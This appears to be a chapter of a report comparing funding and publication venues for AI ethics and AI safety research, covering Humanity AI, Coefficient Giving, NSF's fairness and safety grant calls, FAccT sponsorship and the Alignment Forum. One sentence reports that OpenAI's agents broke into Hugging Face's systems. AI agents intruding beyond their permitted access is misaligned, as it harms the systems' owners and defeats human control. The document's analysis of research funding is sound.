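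These grants also went to organisations, whereas Open Philanthropy's fellowship paid individual doctoral students. Someone who wanted to spend five years on fairness would more often have sought funding from a university, a company or a public programme such as the National Science Foundation's. Ethics organisations also combined such sources. Data & Society, a New York institute that studies the social effects of technology, names Ford, MacArthur, Open Society, Microsoft and the National Science Foundation among its 2016 supporters in its *Funder List*.

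### Humanity AI

In October 2025 ten foundations promised $500 million over five years under the name Humanity AI. They are Ford, MacArthur, Omidyar Network, Mozilla, Kapor, Doris Duke, Lumina, Mellon, Packard and the Siegel Family Endowment. Palfrey said in the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* that the stakes were too high to leave decisions to "a handful of companies". Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI launches $500 million commitment to mobilize civil society* (2025) described giving communities "beyond Silicon Valley" a stake in AI.

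The $500 million covers democracy, education, culture, work and security (which includes driverless cars and automated lending), not only AI ethics research. It combines a shared fund with "aligned" grants that each foundation makes from its own budget, such as the package in the MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People*. Some of the aligned money might have gone to the same recipients anyway.

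The shared fund made its first grants in May 2026, worth $8 million. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists ten organisations that received $500,000 each, including DAIR, the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, and the Partnership on AI, where companies and civil society groups meet. Data & Society is leading a further $3 million project that will start with discussions of AI in public libraries. None of the recipients is mainly an alignment research group.

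The other $10 million was for an open call, which Humanity AI (2026) announced in September with a deadline six weeks later. Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) sets these conditions:

- A grant is worth between $75,000 and $1 million and lasts up to three years.
- The work must take place in the United States and deal with education, labour or culture.
- The people whom a technology affects must set the project's goals and lead the work.
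- Projects that build on AI models get priority if the models are open, meaning that anyone can download them.
- Work that is "primarily about research" without community leadership and action is out of scope.

The last condition would exclude most FAccT papers and nearly all safety research. Humanity AI's examples include evaluations centred on overlooked communities, so our researcher on unequal answers could take part if, say, an association of immigrant students ran the project and used her tests to challenge a chatbot at their college. But she would be helping with the association's campaign, and might not get the controlled experiment she needs for a thesis.

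A researcher whose project involves immigrant students would have to write two proposals to apply to both Humanity AI and Coefficient Giving, with different leaders, methods and measures of success. The Coefficient Giving proposal would have to show that her work bears on catastrophic risk, and the Humanity AI proposal that the students are in charge. Neither funder objects to the other's concern, but each has so many requirements specific to its own that a project between the two would need to be redesigned for each.

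### Comparing the two streams

Humanity AI's pledge averages $100 million a year, about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving alone expected to commit to AI safety in 2026. Coefficient Giving's largest safety grant, $160 million for a new alignment research organisation called Resolution, is 320 times the size of DAIR's grant from Humanity AI. Coefficient Giving's $10 million grant for Tsimerman's institute is as large as Humanity AI's entire open call.

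The funding gap between ethics and safety organisations has widened. In 2016 Open Philanthropy helped to found the Berkeley centre, a safety institute, with $5.6 million over five years. DAIR, an ethics institute, started in 2021 with $3.7 million, not far below that. Five years later Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, was getting more than $70 million over two years.

The older foundations could afford to give more. The Ford Foundation has an endowment of $16 billion, more than twice the roughly $7 billion that Coefficient Giving has given away since 2011. Ford spreads its money over many kinds of inequality, and AI is a small part of one programme, while Coefficient Giving ranks AI among the most important problems in the world. The difference in their AI funding follows from these beliefs. This supports the view that belief came before money, though here the beliefs are the donors'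 rather than the researchers'.

Berger's account of the decision supports this. He told Smith that the organisation took up AI safety, which seemed weird at the time, because a disaster was unlikely but would be enormous. Without philanthropy, he said, institutions such as Redwood "clearly would not exist". He has an interest in saying so, but it is hard to think of anyone else who would have paid for them at the time.

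The streams may also have stayed apart because effective altruist funders prefer neglected problems. Berger cited this preference as one reason for not spending more on American democracy. By the same reasoning, once Ford and MacArthur were paying for work on algorithmic bias, Open Philanthropy had less reason to fund it too, even if it admired the work.

A preference for neglected fields can't be the whole explanation. By 2026 safety had far more funding than ethics, so that preference should have begun to favor ethics, but Coefficient Giving nearly tripled its spending on safety. It evidently gives more weight to its estimate of the stakes than to how much others are giving.

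### Funders who paid for both

If many funders backed both ethics and safety, the idea that money sorted researchers would be in trouble. A few did, in different ways.

Open Philanthropy's fellowship is the best example of a private funder supporting both fairness and alignment students. It funded them in the same programme and introduced them to each other. This weakens the claim that safety funders excluded everyone interested in social harm, at least for technical students up to 2021. But six students in five years are too few to keep two growing fields connected.

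The Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy each paid half the cost of five of the 2022 fellows. All five described work on alignment or on keeping more capable systems safe, so these were two safety funders cooperating.

Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, funds a wider range of work. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* says that the foundation's AI grants mostly support beneficial uses and faster progress, and that it also funds academic research on safety. It is an attractive source of money for a professor who dislikes both the "ethics" and "safety" labels, but its 27 safety grants in 2025 were worth $10 million, less than 3% of what Coefficient Giving committed that year.

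The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in the company, is potentially much bigger. The *Bulletin* expects it to spend about $250 million on AI safety in 2026, after spending nothing the year before. It also supports community groups, which is very different from paying researchers to find out whom AI harms. The foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026) reports first-round grants of $40.5 million to 208 groups, and its *Supporting Communities* (2026) announces another $50 million for 163 nonprofits. Recipients include arts organisations, local news outlets and charities that help people find housing. They can use the money to explore how AI might help them, and are free to choose any tool or none.

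The divide between donors is fairly loose, and older foundations are also crossing it. The Rockefeller Foundation (2026), an early supporter of DAIR, joined the OpenAI Foundation in a $50 million programme to improve city services with AI. However, this programme too is about using AI rather than studying its dangers.

These funders are only weak evidence against the claim that funding sorted researchers into ethics and safety. If a foundation has one programme for safety and another for communities, a researcher whose work spans both still has to choose where to apply, and each programme's staff will judge her by their own criteria. The evidence against the claim would be much stronger if a large funder had invited proposals that address both kinds of harm and scored them on how well they did so. The early fellowship came closest to this, because it left its criteria vague.

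### Money from the AI companies

The largest change in private funding may come after Anthropic and OpenAI go public, when their employees and founders could give away their shares. Smith reports that Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated the two listings would create $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Berger said that if donors spent a tenth of that each year, they would spend about $40 billion annually, four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Fortune (2026) cites a Forbes estimate of roughly $300 billion over several years.

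Both figures describe wealth that might go to any cause, and both depend on share prices and on what several thousand people decide to do, so neither is a forecast of AI safety funding. Charitable giving in the United States totaled $617.2 billion in 2025, so $40 billion would add about 6%. If only 5% of the $40 billion went to AI safety, that would be $2 billion a year, twice what Coefficient Giving expected to commit in 2026.

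Other causes are already competing for this money. Campaigners against factory farming have held informal dinners at AI companies, including OpenAI, and Fortune reports that one of their appeals raised $2.3 million. Effective altruists have long supported both farm animal welfare and AI safety. The new donors seem likely to give through networks they already know, which are much closer to the safety community than to DAIR.

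The source of the money may divide researchers. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) argues that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on the market value of the companies under scrutiny. Redwood Research shows how this could happen. It helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It runs largely on grants from Coefficient Giving, which could soon draw on the fortunes of AI company staff. Ethics researchers who refuse company money on principle may refuse this money too.

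Coefficient Giving says it is giving so much now partly to make safety organisations large enough to use bigger sums from the new donors well. Redwood and a handful of others could then absorb another $20 million without much difficulty. Few ethics organisations have had that chance to grow, so even a donor who cared equally about both fields might find it easier to give to safety.

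## Two government grant programmes with the same budget

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which provides most federal money for basic computer science, ran a grant programme on fair AI and later another on safe AI. It planned to spend about $20 million on each. Private funders of ethics and safety differ in almost everything, including their wealth and politics. NSF used its usual peer review and the same 15-page limit for both programmes, so its two calls for proposals offer a cleaner comparison than private funding does of what researchers had to do under each label.

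The fairness programme made awards in three rounds, from 2020 to 2022. NSF and Amazon each planned to contribute about $10 million, according to Nextgov's *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias*. NSF's partners in the safety programme were Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money. NSF budgeted $10 million a year for two years in its call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023). Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant towards this, a quarter of the planned total.

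Neither programme was large enough to build a field. Brookings' *How the National Science Foundation is taking on fairness in AI* puts NSF's own spending on the fairness programme at about $3.3 million a year, compared with an AI budget of $868 million in 2021. The two programmes never competed for applicants, because the last fairness deadline was in August 2021 and the first safety deadline was in May 2023.

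### The calls side by side

The table compares the safety call with the last fairness call, which NSF issued in 2021.

| | Fairness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Trustworthy AI that people will readily accept | AI whose safety researchers can establish with high confidence |
| Topics | Transparency, explainability, accountability, inclusivity, bias, participatory design | Robustness, resilience to rare extreme events, reliability under uncertainty and human error, safe behaviour in unfamiliar settings |
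| Required sections | Transformative research; embedding innovation in real systems; evaluation | Components; rationale; safety plan; validation |
| Out of scope | Projects without a clear fairness motive or any computational innovation | Projects that make a system safer only by making it more accurate; defence against attackers |
| Size of award | $600,000 to $1 million | Up to $1.5 million |

If a proposal lacked a required section, NSF rejected it without review. NSF also told applicants to begin their titles with "FAI" for fairness or "SLES" for safety, so researchers had to label each proposal as one or the other.

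The safety sections were more demanding. Under "Rationale", applicants had to say in plain language what safety meant for their whole system, in terms they could prove mathematically or test empirically. The "Safety Plan" had to state the conditions under which the system would be safe and give a method for measuring how far it met the standard. "Validation" had to show that the guarantees held in simulations, prototypes or real systems.

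The technical work in the two programmes overlaps considerably, and a statistician could offer much the same mathematics to both. For the fairness programme, NSF invited algorithms that adjust when different groups of people produce different data, statistical methods for detecting bias in running systems, and ways to explain a model's reasoning. For the safety programme, it invited work on changing conditions, methods for monitoring systems in use, and ways to inspect a model's internal logic.

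NSF's social science directorate co-sponsored the fairness programme, while the safety programme came from the computing directorate alone. Applicants to the fairness programme also had to explain how their team would work together, in a plan of up to two pages. Even in this programme, social scientists had a secondary role. In the first call, in 2019, NSF expected the lead investigator to have expertise in computer science. By 2021 it had added sociology and economics to its list of relevant fields, but it now required the lead investigator to have that computer science expertise.

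The safety programme's emphasis also differed from the AI safety community's. Open Philanthropy filed its grant under potential risks from advanced AI, but NSF's programme description has nothing about extinction or superintelligence. Its examples of areas where failures matter are health care, criminal justice, finance and autonomous vehicles. Federal News Network described the aim as applying to software what engineers had learned from bridges and aeroplanes. NSF came closest to the alignment problem when it warned about systems "competently achieving unintended objectives".

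### What the partners could see and influence

NSF chose the winners in both programmes. Amazon could not observe the reviews or see the proposals, and received only summary figures, such as the number of submissions. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could observe the reviews and read proposals, panel summaries and reviewers' comments without the reviewers' names.

Amazon had more rights after NSF picked the winners. It paid them through separate contracts or gifts, and could require its own reports, meetings and site visits. Winners had to license their inventions to NSF and Amazon for free and publish their code under a permissive open-source licence. Amazon's researchers could advise a project only if the winners agreed, and could not direct it.

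Brookings noticed that AI systems "readily accepted" by the public would suit Amazon very well, but found no reason to think the company had compromised NSF's independence. None of the grant winners whom it contacted had concerns about the selection. (Brookings discloses that NSF and Amazon are both among its donors.)

A partner can affect who applies for a grant even if it doesn't choose the winners. The fairness programme grew out of a conversation between NSF and Amazon, according to NSF's *Supporting the Foundation of Fairness in AI*. Both programmes' partners probably influenced the choice of subject, though who drafted which sentences is not public.

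### One project, two proposals

Suppose a researcher studies a model that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. Judges consult the model when deciding whom to release before trial. She tests it on 1,000 people from each of two racial groups. The numbers are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Not arrested again | 500 | 700 |
| Of these, wrongly rated high-risk | 200 | 140 |
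| Arrested again | 500 | 300 |
| Of these, wrongly rated low-risk | 100 | 160 |
| Overall accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 20% |

A risk-scoring model can be equally accurate for two groups even though harmless people in one group are twice as likely as those in the other to get a high-risk rating. COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool used in American courts, became notorious for this pattern. One project in the fairness programme asked members of the public about it, and they slightly preferred equal false positive rates to equal accuracy.

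In the fairness proposal, she presents the gap between 40% and 20% as the problem. Under "Transformative research", she proposes an algorithm that narrows the gap and asks which definition of fairness a court should use. To embed the work in a real system, she plans a trial in a county court, with a criminologist on the team and interviews with defendants about whether they can understand and challenge their scores. Her evaluation covers the remaining gap and what defendants made of the explanations.

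In the safety proposal, she presents the model as part of a system that includes the judge and a monitor for unusual data. Her rationale is that a wrong score can put a harmless person in jail, and she promises that the false positive rate will stay below 25% in every group, with 95% confidence. Her safety plan lists conditions that could break this promise, such as a new policing policy, and she designs the monitor to withdraw the scores if any of these conditions occurs. She tests the system on records from other counties and on simulated changes in the law.

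Both proposals could use the same data and much of the same code, but they define success differently. False positive rates of 24% for one group and 5% for the other would meet her safety target but leave a gap of 19 percentage points. A rate of 40% for both groups would close the gap but miss the safety target.

She could try to satisfy both by using a small gap as her safety property. NSF said its list of safety notions was not exhaustive, so this might have been in scope, but a reviewer who expected a paper on robots might not have liked it.

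The safety call's requirement for error bounds would also have helped small groups. If a researcher finds 100 false positives among 500 harmless people, the observed rate is 20% and she can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 23%. With 10 among 50, the observed rate is the same but the upper limit is around 30%, so she cannot promise to stay under 25%. She would have to collect more data on the smaller group, which a fairness researcher would want anyway.

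The interviews are the part most likely to be cut. In the safety proposal she could justify asking judges how they misread scores, because NSF listed human error among its concerns. It would be harder to justify asking defendants whether they think the process is legitimate.

### Who won

The fairness programme funded 34 projects, 21 in its first two rounds and 13 in 2022. The safety programme funded 11 in its first round. These counts are from NSF's award announcements and don't reflect later federal cancellations of fairness-related grants.

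The safety awards were larger. NSF gave the first 11 a total of $10.9 million, or about $1 million each. For the last fairness round, it announced up to $9.5 million, or about $730,000 each. Amazon Science, the company's research website, listed individual amounts for those fairness awards that add up to only $6.3 million, probably because they leave out Amazon's share. The budgets on NSF's own website leave out that share, according to NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon*.

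Most of the safety winners proposed work on robots, vehicles, power grids or general methods for controlling machines. Only two of the 11 summaries, one from Harvard and a joint one from UCLA and Illinois, are mainly about generative AI. None is about criminal justice, although NSF had named it as a suitable subject. NSF may have received no such proposals, or it may have turned them down.

Criminal justice was a common subject among the fairness awards. At least three of the 11 projects NSF (2021) announced in the second round dealt with courts, criminal justice or law enforcement. A 2022 award to Bowling Green State University is close to the fairness version of the example. Trent Buskirk and Kelly Murphy planned to generate explanations for young offenders' risk scores, test whether the young people and officials understood the explanations, and check whether the scores worked equally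 well across race and gender.

Some awards could have fitted either programme. According to NSF's summary, the UCLA and Illinois safety project will "prevent bias and discrimination" as well as reduce unexpected failures. In the fairness programme, Cynthia Rudin's team at Duke won a grant to help doctors treat critically ill patients at risk of seizures. The published abstract is about interpretability and uncertainty, and does not contain the words "fair" or "bias". Another team in the fairness programme, led from the University of Texas at Dallas, studied models that go wrong when conditions change, as loan risks did during the pandemic. Virginia Tech and Berkeley won a safety award to study the same general problem in power systems.

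At least five universities took part in both programmes: Harvard, Illinois, Pennsylvania, Virginia and Arizona State. It is harder to tell whether any individual did, because NSF's announcement of the safety awards lists institutions but not investigators. Pennsylvania won two safety awards. Rajeev Alur, Osbert Bastani, Dinesh Jayaraman and Eric Wong are the investigators on one (Jayaraman, 2025, *Specification-Guided Safety for Vision-Based Robot Learners*), and Nikolai Matni and George Pappas are on the other (Mallon, 2023, *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*).

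None of these six is among the 39 investigators on the 2022 fairness awards, and none is named on the earlier fairness projects described by Carnegie Mellon University, NYU (2021) and Holloway, in *Tong wins NSF-Amazon award to improve AI fairness*. But the 39 include Aaron Roth and Michael Kearns, who work in the same Pennsylvania department as the four on Alur's team.

That check covered only two of the 11 safety awards, and even a complete check might reveal little. At the 2022 rate, the 34 fairness awards would have had about 100 investigators. If the 11 safety awards had 33, and both groups were drawn at random from a pool of 5,000 eligible computer scientists (the pool size is a guess), the expected number of people in both groups would be 100 × 33 / 5,000, or about 0.7. So finding no one who won both kinds of award would be unsurprising even if nothing had sorted researchers.

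### Whether the wording changed the research

Winners adopted NSF's language. In the safety call, NSF hoped for "sound design principles" that practitioners could use to meet safety specifications, and wanted systems "robust to extreme events". One safety award's abstract, posted on CPS-VO, a website for researchers who combine computing with physical systems, repeats both phrases in almost the same surrounding words. In three of the 13 fairness abstracts from 2022, winners promise to bring their work into "real systems" or "real-world systems", wording similar to the heading of a required section.

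This is good evidence of pressure on how researchers describe their work, but weak evidence about the work itself. Applicants everywhere borrow a funder's phrases, and a team that has built safe robots for years can easily add them to a proposal. Some winners also resisted the usual framing. Roth and Kearns set out to challenge the assumption that greater fairness must reduce accuracy, and a Harvard team questioned whether equal statistics across groups are the right goal.

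The award lists would look the same if the grants had simply gone to researchers whose work already fit the programme. According to the University of Pennsylvania's ASSET Center, the team led by Alur proposed to train a robot to cook pasta and set a table while obeying precise logical rules. Researchers with a background in formal logic and robotics could fill in a "Safety Plan" without giving anything up, and perhaps those who couldn't never applied.

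Because the fairness programme came first, NSF could test whether the safety programme converted researchers from one field to the other. Some people who failed to win fairness money in 2021 may have applied for safety money in 2023, and NSF should have both proposals on file. If their experiments stayed the same, the safety label changed only how they described their work. If tests of extreme events replaced interviews with defendants, the call probably changed the research they proposed. NSF would still have to compare these applicants with similar researchers who never applied, because ChatGPT was released between the two deadlines and changed many people's plans regardless of funding.

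## Conferences, workshops and forums

A researcher may apply for a grant every year or two, but she is nearly always writing something that she hopes to publish. Conferences and forums therefore get more chances than funders to influence what she works on. They can do so in several ways:

- In a call for papers, organisers list the topics they want and sometimes the topics they will reject.
- Reviewers, many of them past authors, judge each paper by what their own field considers good work.
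- Some venues limit who may post, and many conferences are hard to attend without money for travel.
- The format suits some work better than other work. A year of interviews is hard to fit into a short paper, and an unfinished argument is easier to publish as a forum post.
- Universities and employers count some publications and ignore others.

It is selection if reviewers reject mixed papers more often than equally good papers on one subject, and conversion if authors cut half of a mixed paper to get it accepted.

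In computer science, a paper at a good conference counts about as much as a journal article, but many lawyers and sociologists need journal articles. FAccT therefore lets authors choose a "non-archival" option. They present their work like everyone else, but only the abstract appears in the proceedings, so they can still submit the full paper to a law review.

### What FAccT publishes

FAccT's first programme, in 2018, had 17 papers. For its ninth conference, in Montréal in June 2026, FAccT (2026) received 985 submissions, 21% more than the year before, and accepted 325. The table shows the main focus the authors gave.

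| Main focus | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations and evaluation practices | 115 | 35% |
| Experiences and interactions | 78 | 24% |
| Power and practice | 40 | 12% |
| System development and deployment | 32 | 10% |
| Law and policy | 30 | 9% |
| Normative foundations and implications | 30 | 9% |

The largest area is evaluation, where many safety researchers also work. In their call for 2027, FAccT's organisers invite papers on red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), "value alignment and human feedback" and "sociotechnical approaches to AI safety". But they rule out work that lacks "deep engagement" with the social side of computing or is "focused on purely hypothetical concerns".

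A proof that a future superintelligence would resist being switched off would probably fail both tests, while a study of whether today's chatbots deceive their users could pass, especially if it included the users. The rule leaves reviewers a lot of discretion, because the same call also invites foresight studies and research on "envisioned" systems. It also conflicts with the view of safety researchers, who think loss of control should be studied while it is still hypothetical, just as an engineer should study how a bridge might collapse before it is built.

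Three anonymous reviewers and an area chair assess each paper submitted to FAccT. The conference says reviewers will apply the scholarly standards of the paper's area, so they should not judge an ethnography by the standards of statistics (FAccT, 2026). All authors must also sign up to review, which helps one year's standards persist into the next.

In 2026 the organisers let authors revise and resubmit for the first time. Area chairs accepted 109 papers outright and sent 304 back for changes, of which 216 were later accepted. Two-thirds of the papers in the programme had therefore been revised at reviewers' request. Reviewers probably asked mostly for clearer methods or more careful claims. But the organisers now have 304 pairs of drafts, with the reviewers' instructions, and could test for conversion unusually directly by checking how often mixed papers had to cut their safety half.

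Safety hardly came up when FAccT's members discussed the conference's future. *Taking Stock at FAccT* (Dudy, Simson and Long, 2026) describes a consultation in the summer of 2025. Participants completed sentences such as "FAccT should…" and voted on each other's statements. Of the 59 usable statements, nine were about industry and 13 about geography and culture, but none mentioned AI safety, alignment or effective altruism. The 128 voters were volunteers, equal to about 6.5% of the members of FAccT's main online channel, and six people at a workshop had written more than half of the statements. Still, if members had felt threatened by safety researchers, someone would probably have mentioned them.

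*What the FAccT?*, a newsletter about the 2024 conference in Rio de Janeiro, gives a different impression. Its author sensed an ideological battle "simmering" between effective altruists, who treated harm as a matter of numbers, and activists, who cared about the experience of the people affected. The author also had probably their longest conversation yet with someone from the AI safety community, and found it informative. This is one person's account, but it shows that some safety people attended FAccT a year after the public quarrel of 2023.

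### Who pays for FAccT

Companies and foundations have both supported FAccT since it began. In 2021, its executive committee suspended Google as a sponsor, about a week after the company dismissed Margaret Mitchell and three months after Timnit Gebru's exit. Both women had helped to run the conference. Michael Ekstrand, who co-chaired sponsorship, told VentureBeat that Google's sponsorship would not be in the community's best interests that year, and told Times Higher Education that Google would be "on equal footing" with other organisations the next time. DeepMind, which has the same parent company as Google, remained a sponsor.

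For 2022 the organisers let the conference's steering committee vote on sponsors, and it turned down Google and Meta. Barocas and Hildebrandt (2023), in *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review*, list the sponsors who did pay:

| Sponsor | Type | Amount in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, Sony AI, Amazon | Companies | $75,000 each |
| Luminate | Foundation | $75,000 |
| Sloan | Foundation | $20,000 |
| Naver, LG, Twitter | Companies | $10,000 each |
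| MacArthur | Foundation | $10,000 |
| Microsoft | Company | $5,000 |

Companies supplied 71% of the $365,000, and sponsorship made up nearly half of the conference's income. Accepting DeepMind while rejecting Google is hard to defend on principle. Barocas and Hildebrandt suspected that the committee was mainly avoiding companies that had recently been in the news.

FAccT's sponsors get no say over papers, speakers or how the conference spends their money. For $75,000, its *Sponsorship Policy* offers a sponsor logo display, thanks from the stage, eight free places and the contact details of attendees who agree to share them. The contact details may matter most for researchers' careers because they give a company a head start in recruiting. Barocas and Hildebrandt proposed a similar list for universities, governments and civil society groups.

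MacArthur has been the most regular supporter among the foundations. Its grant page, MacArthur Foundation's *Association for Computing Machinery*, lists grants of $10,000 to $40,000 for each conference from 2019 to 2024, followed by $150,000 over three years from 2026. The sponsor lists for 2019, 2021 and 2022 do not include Open Philanthropy, although the 2021 list includes OpenAI. The largest donor to AI safety thus seems to have had little involvement in the main ethics conference, while companies building advanced AI helped pay for it.

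### The argument that companies captured the conference

In *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) argue that companies use FAccT to certify their commitment to ethics. They object that company-funded papers and papers critical of companies appear in the same proceedings with the same standing, so outsiders see a field in agreement. A critic who publishes or reviews there lends credibility to research she might reject. They don't claim that sponsors dictate results.

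Their main example is a 2021 paper about Pymetrics, a company that sold software for screening job applicants. Christo Wilson of Northeastern University and his colleagues audited the software with money from Pymetrics and within limits it set. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for Pymetrics, including its chief executive. They tested the software against the "four-fifths rule" in American employment guidelines, under which every group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If the software passes 50% of men, for instance, it should pass at least 40% of women.

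The software met this standard, and Pymetrics advertised it as "independently audited". Young and colleagues object that the audit relied on the company's definition of fairness and did not cover how such software affects the balance of power between employers and workers. Wilson, who sat on FAccT's executive committee when the conference accepted the paper, disclosed the funding and the limits in the published version. But reviewers do not see authors' names, a rule that protects unknown researchers from favouritism but here probably also hid a conflict of interest.

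Young and colleagues wanted computing researchers to set up a shared register of funding. They also wanted the FAccT conference to hold open debates and to include many more activists and advocates, perhaps as a majority. FAccT already had a track for such people, CRAFT, which it describes as a bridge to journalists, organisers, artists and advocates. Young and colleagues thought CRAFT was too far from the main programme.

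Barocas and Hildebrandt's review, which the executive committee commissioned, is the nearest thing to an official reply. Barocas, who co-organised the original 2014 workshop, works for Microsoft, and the review states that he has a conflict of interest. It accepts that sponsorship can distort research and keep people away who don't want to seem to endorse a sponsor. It also makes a case for taking company money:

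- Sponsorship helps poorer people to attend. In 2022 FAccT spent $190,000 on travel and accessibility grants, more than it collected in registration fees.
- It works as a rough tax on companies that contribute to the problems under discussion.
- Foundation money is not pure either, because much of it comes from industrial fortunes and sits in technology shares.
- An academic conference that relies on foundations may take money from campaign groups that have nowhere else to go.

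The review ends with 22 recommendations, including that no sponsor should provide more than 20% of sponsorship income, that registration fees should cover the essential costs, and that committee members with ties to a sponsor or its competitors should not vote on that sponsor. At the time, 18 people, a quarter of the steering committee, had company ties, seven of them to Microsoft. FAccT has since adopted at least one recommendation, a statement that accepting money does not imply endorsement. Barocas and Hildebrandt were told to consider only sponsorship of the conference itself, so they did not address company-funded research such as the Pymetrics audit.

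The Pymetrics case shows convincingly how a company can exploit one paper. It is weak evidence that companies captured the whole conference, since Young and colleagues did not compare company-funded papers with independent ones, and FAccT published their accusation. They cite a theory that universities strengthen themselves by absorbing their critics, which could explain why FAccT published it. But then both publishing and rejecting criticism would count as signs of capture, which makes the claim hard to test.

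FAccT's members remain divided over company money. At a meeting during the 2025 conference, a speaker who raised concerns about it received a standing ovation. When Dudy and colleagues let people vote anonymously, they found no consensus on how much company money was acceptable, and 72% opposed ending financial support for attendees as a way to reduce the need for sponsors.

This dispute is between company-friendly researchers and activists, rather than between ethics and safety researchers. If sponsorship drove the fiercest critics out of FAccT, those who stayed would have been closer in method to safety researchers, and the gap between the ethics and safety communities might even have narrowed.

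### The Alignment Forum and LessWrong

The Alignment Forum opened in 2018 as a site for research on aligning very powerful AI with human values. The team behind LessWrong, a public forum associated with the rationalist movement, built and runs it. According to the Alignment Forum's guide for newcomers, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, it had between 50 and 100 members in 2021. Only members could post without review, and they could also promote other people's LessWrong posts to the forum.

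Working on alignment for a living is not enough to become a member. The guide advises newcomers to post a lot of good work on LessWrong, and says they are likely to be offered membership only once several existing members are excited about that work. It explains that members act as curators, which requires "significant trust".

Non-members can submit work directly to the AI Alignment Forum, which promises a decision within three days and at least one sentence of explanation for any rejection. In the meantime, the post appears on LessWrong, where anyone can discuss it. By 2021 several hundred researchers had contributed to the forum, far more than it had members, so non-members were evidently getting work onto it.

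The Alignment Forum and FAccT have rules that reflect almost opposite ideas of fairness to newcomers. FAccT hides authors' names from reviewers, so a stranger with one excellent paper can get in, but an author must normally travel to present it. On LessWrong a stranger can post on the first day without a degree or a fee, but full membership of the Alignment Forum depends on what particular people think of her. This can favour people who resemble existing members, even if every member tries to be fair, because people more easily recognise good work on questions they already ask. An ethics researcher would also have to build her reputation among rationalists, and she may find some of their other interests, such as transhumanism, repellent.

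In 2021 the forum's members included people from OpenAI, DeepMind, the Berkeley centre and the funder Open Philanthropy, along with their collaborators. A good post could therefore reach a future employer or grantmaker directly, which is a reason to write for the forum even if a university gives no credit for it.

### Why some safety researchers skip machine learning conferences

David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish at machine learning conferences. According to Transformer, they usually told him that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, that they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and that they were too busy and nobody wanted to publish there.

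Krueger's list does not include hostile reviewers. If the list is accurate, much of the separation came from safety researchers who never submitted anything, and conference organisers could not have ended it by being more welcoming. But his evidence is informal, and people may stay away because they expect hostility. He says that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe".

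In his post *Publish or perish*, Krueger (2023) made the cynical suggestion that researchers who don't formally publish their work create a "moat" around it, since anyone interested has to come and talk to them, and nobody more skilled turns up to make it obsolete. One reader objected that anyone can follow a link to a forum post, whereas journal articles are often behind paywalls and harder to read. Krueger said he was describing incentives, not accusing anyone of bad motives.

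The usual defence of skipping conferences is that peer review is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which in AI is like three years elsewhere. FAccT took three months in 2026 and will take 20 weeks from deadline to final decision in 2027, after the previous organisers recommended a longer timetable.

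Machine learning researchers routinely post a paper online before submitting it, so slowness explains less than it seems to. The real burden is the work of writing the paper. One full-time alignment researcher argued in the comments on *Publish or perish* that aiming at conferences would cut some people's useful work by half or more. He was working on ideas from neuroscience and had published no peer-reviewed alignment papers in two years, but he thought his posts and conversations had reached more neuroscientists than papers would have.

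Another commenter replied that he was counting the wrong benefits, because publication is a public good, meaning that most of the gain goes to other people. If rewriting a post as a paper takes a month, saves the author two weeks of later explanation and saves other researchers three months, she will probably skip it, although the field would gain. The same commenter added that forum authors often believe they are making progress when a reviewer would quickly point out that somebody had already done the work. Language researchers have similarly complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, keep rediscovering existing methods.

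Both commenters may be right about different people. Someone who already talks to outsiders loses little by avoiding journals. A 24-year-old who has only written for LessWrong may later find that she has nothing to show a university and few contacts outside the safety community.

Attitudes have shifted since 2023. The forum post *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* recommends conferences as a way to get feedback and attract outsiders. It calls interpretability especially suitable for them because it is less speculative than other safety work. A group that calls peer review "a crucial public good" is setting up an Alignment Journal. These changes should bring safety researchers closer to mainstream machine learning, though not necessarily to FAccT.

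### Workshops and prizes

A workshop is a small meeting, usually one day long, attached to a large conference. It suits a young field because the organisers can choose sympathetic reviewers and accept short or unfinished papers. AI ethics began this way in 2014.

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit with funding from Open Philanthropy, ran a machine learning safety workshop at the 2022 NeurIPS conference. It offered $100,000 in prizes, half for the best papers and half for papers that included a good analysis of existential risk. Most conference prizes reward results, but the second half of this money went to researchers for relating their results to a particular danger.

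A researcher who made image classifiers more robust could therefore compete for prize money by adding a few pages about human extinction. If she wrote them despite thinking the connection far-fetched, she had converted at least in her vocabulary. Such a prize rewards the claim that separates the two teams in Harding and Kirk-Giannini's example.

### One paper at four venues

Suppose the researcher who studies unequal answers from language models has finished her project. She has tested several models, interviewed 20 immigrant students and traced part of the problem to training on human ratings. She adds that the same flaw could be dangerous in more capable systems. The next table gives a best guess at how each venue's reviewers or readers would respond, based on the venue's rules and habits.

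| Venue | Likely to reward | Likely to question |
|---|---|---|
| FAccT | The interviews and the harm to real users | The claim about future systems, as too hypothetical |
| Safety workshop | The link to supervising capable models | What the interviews add |
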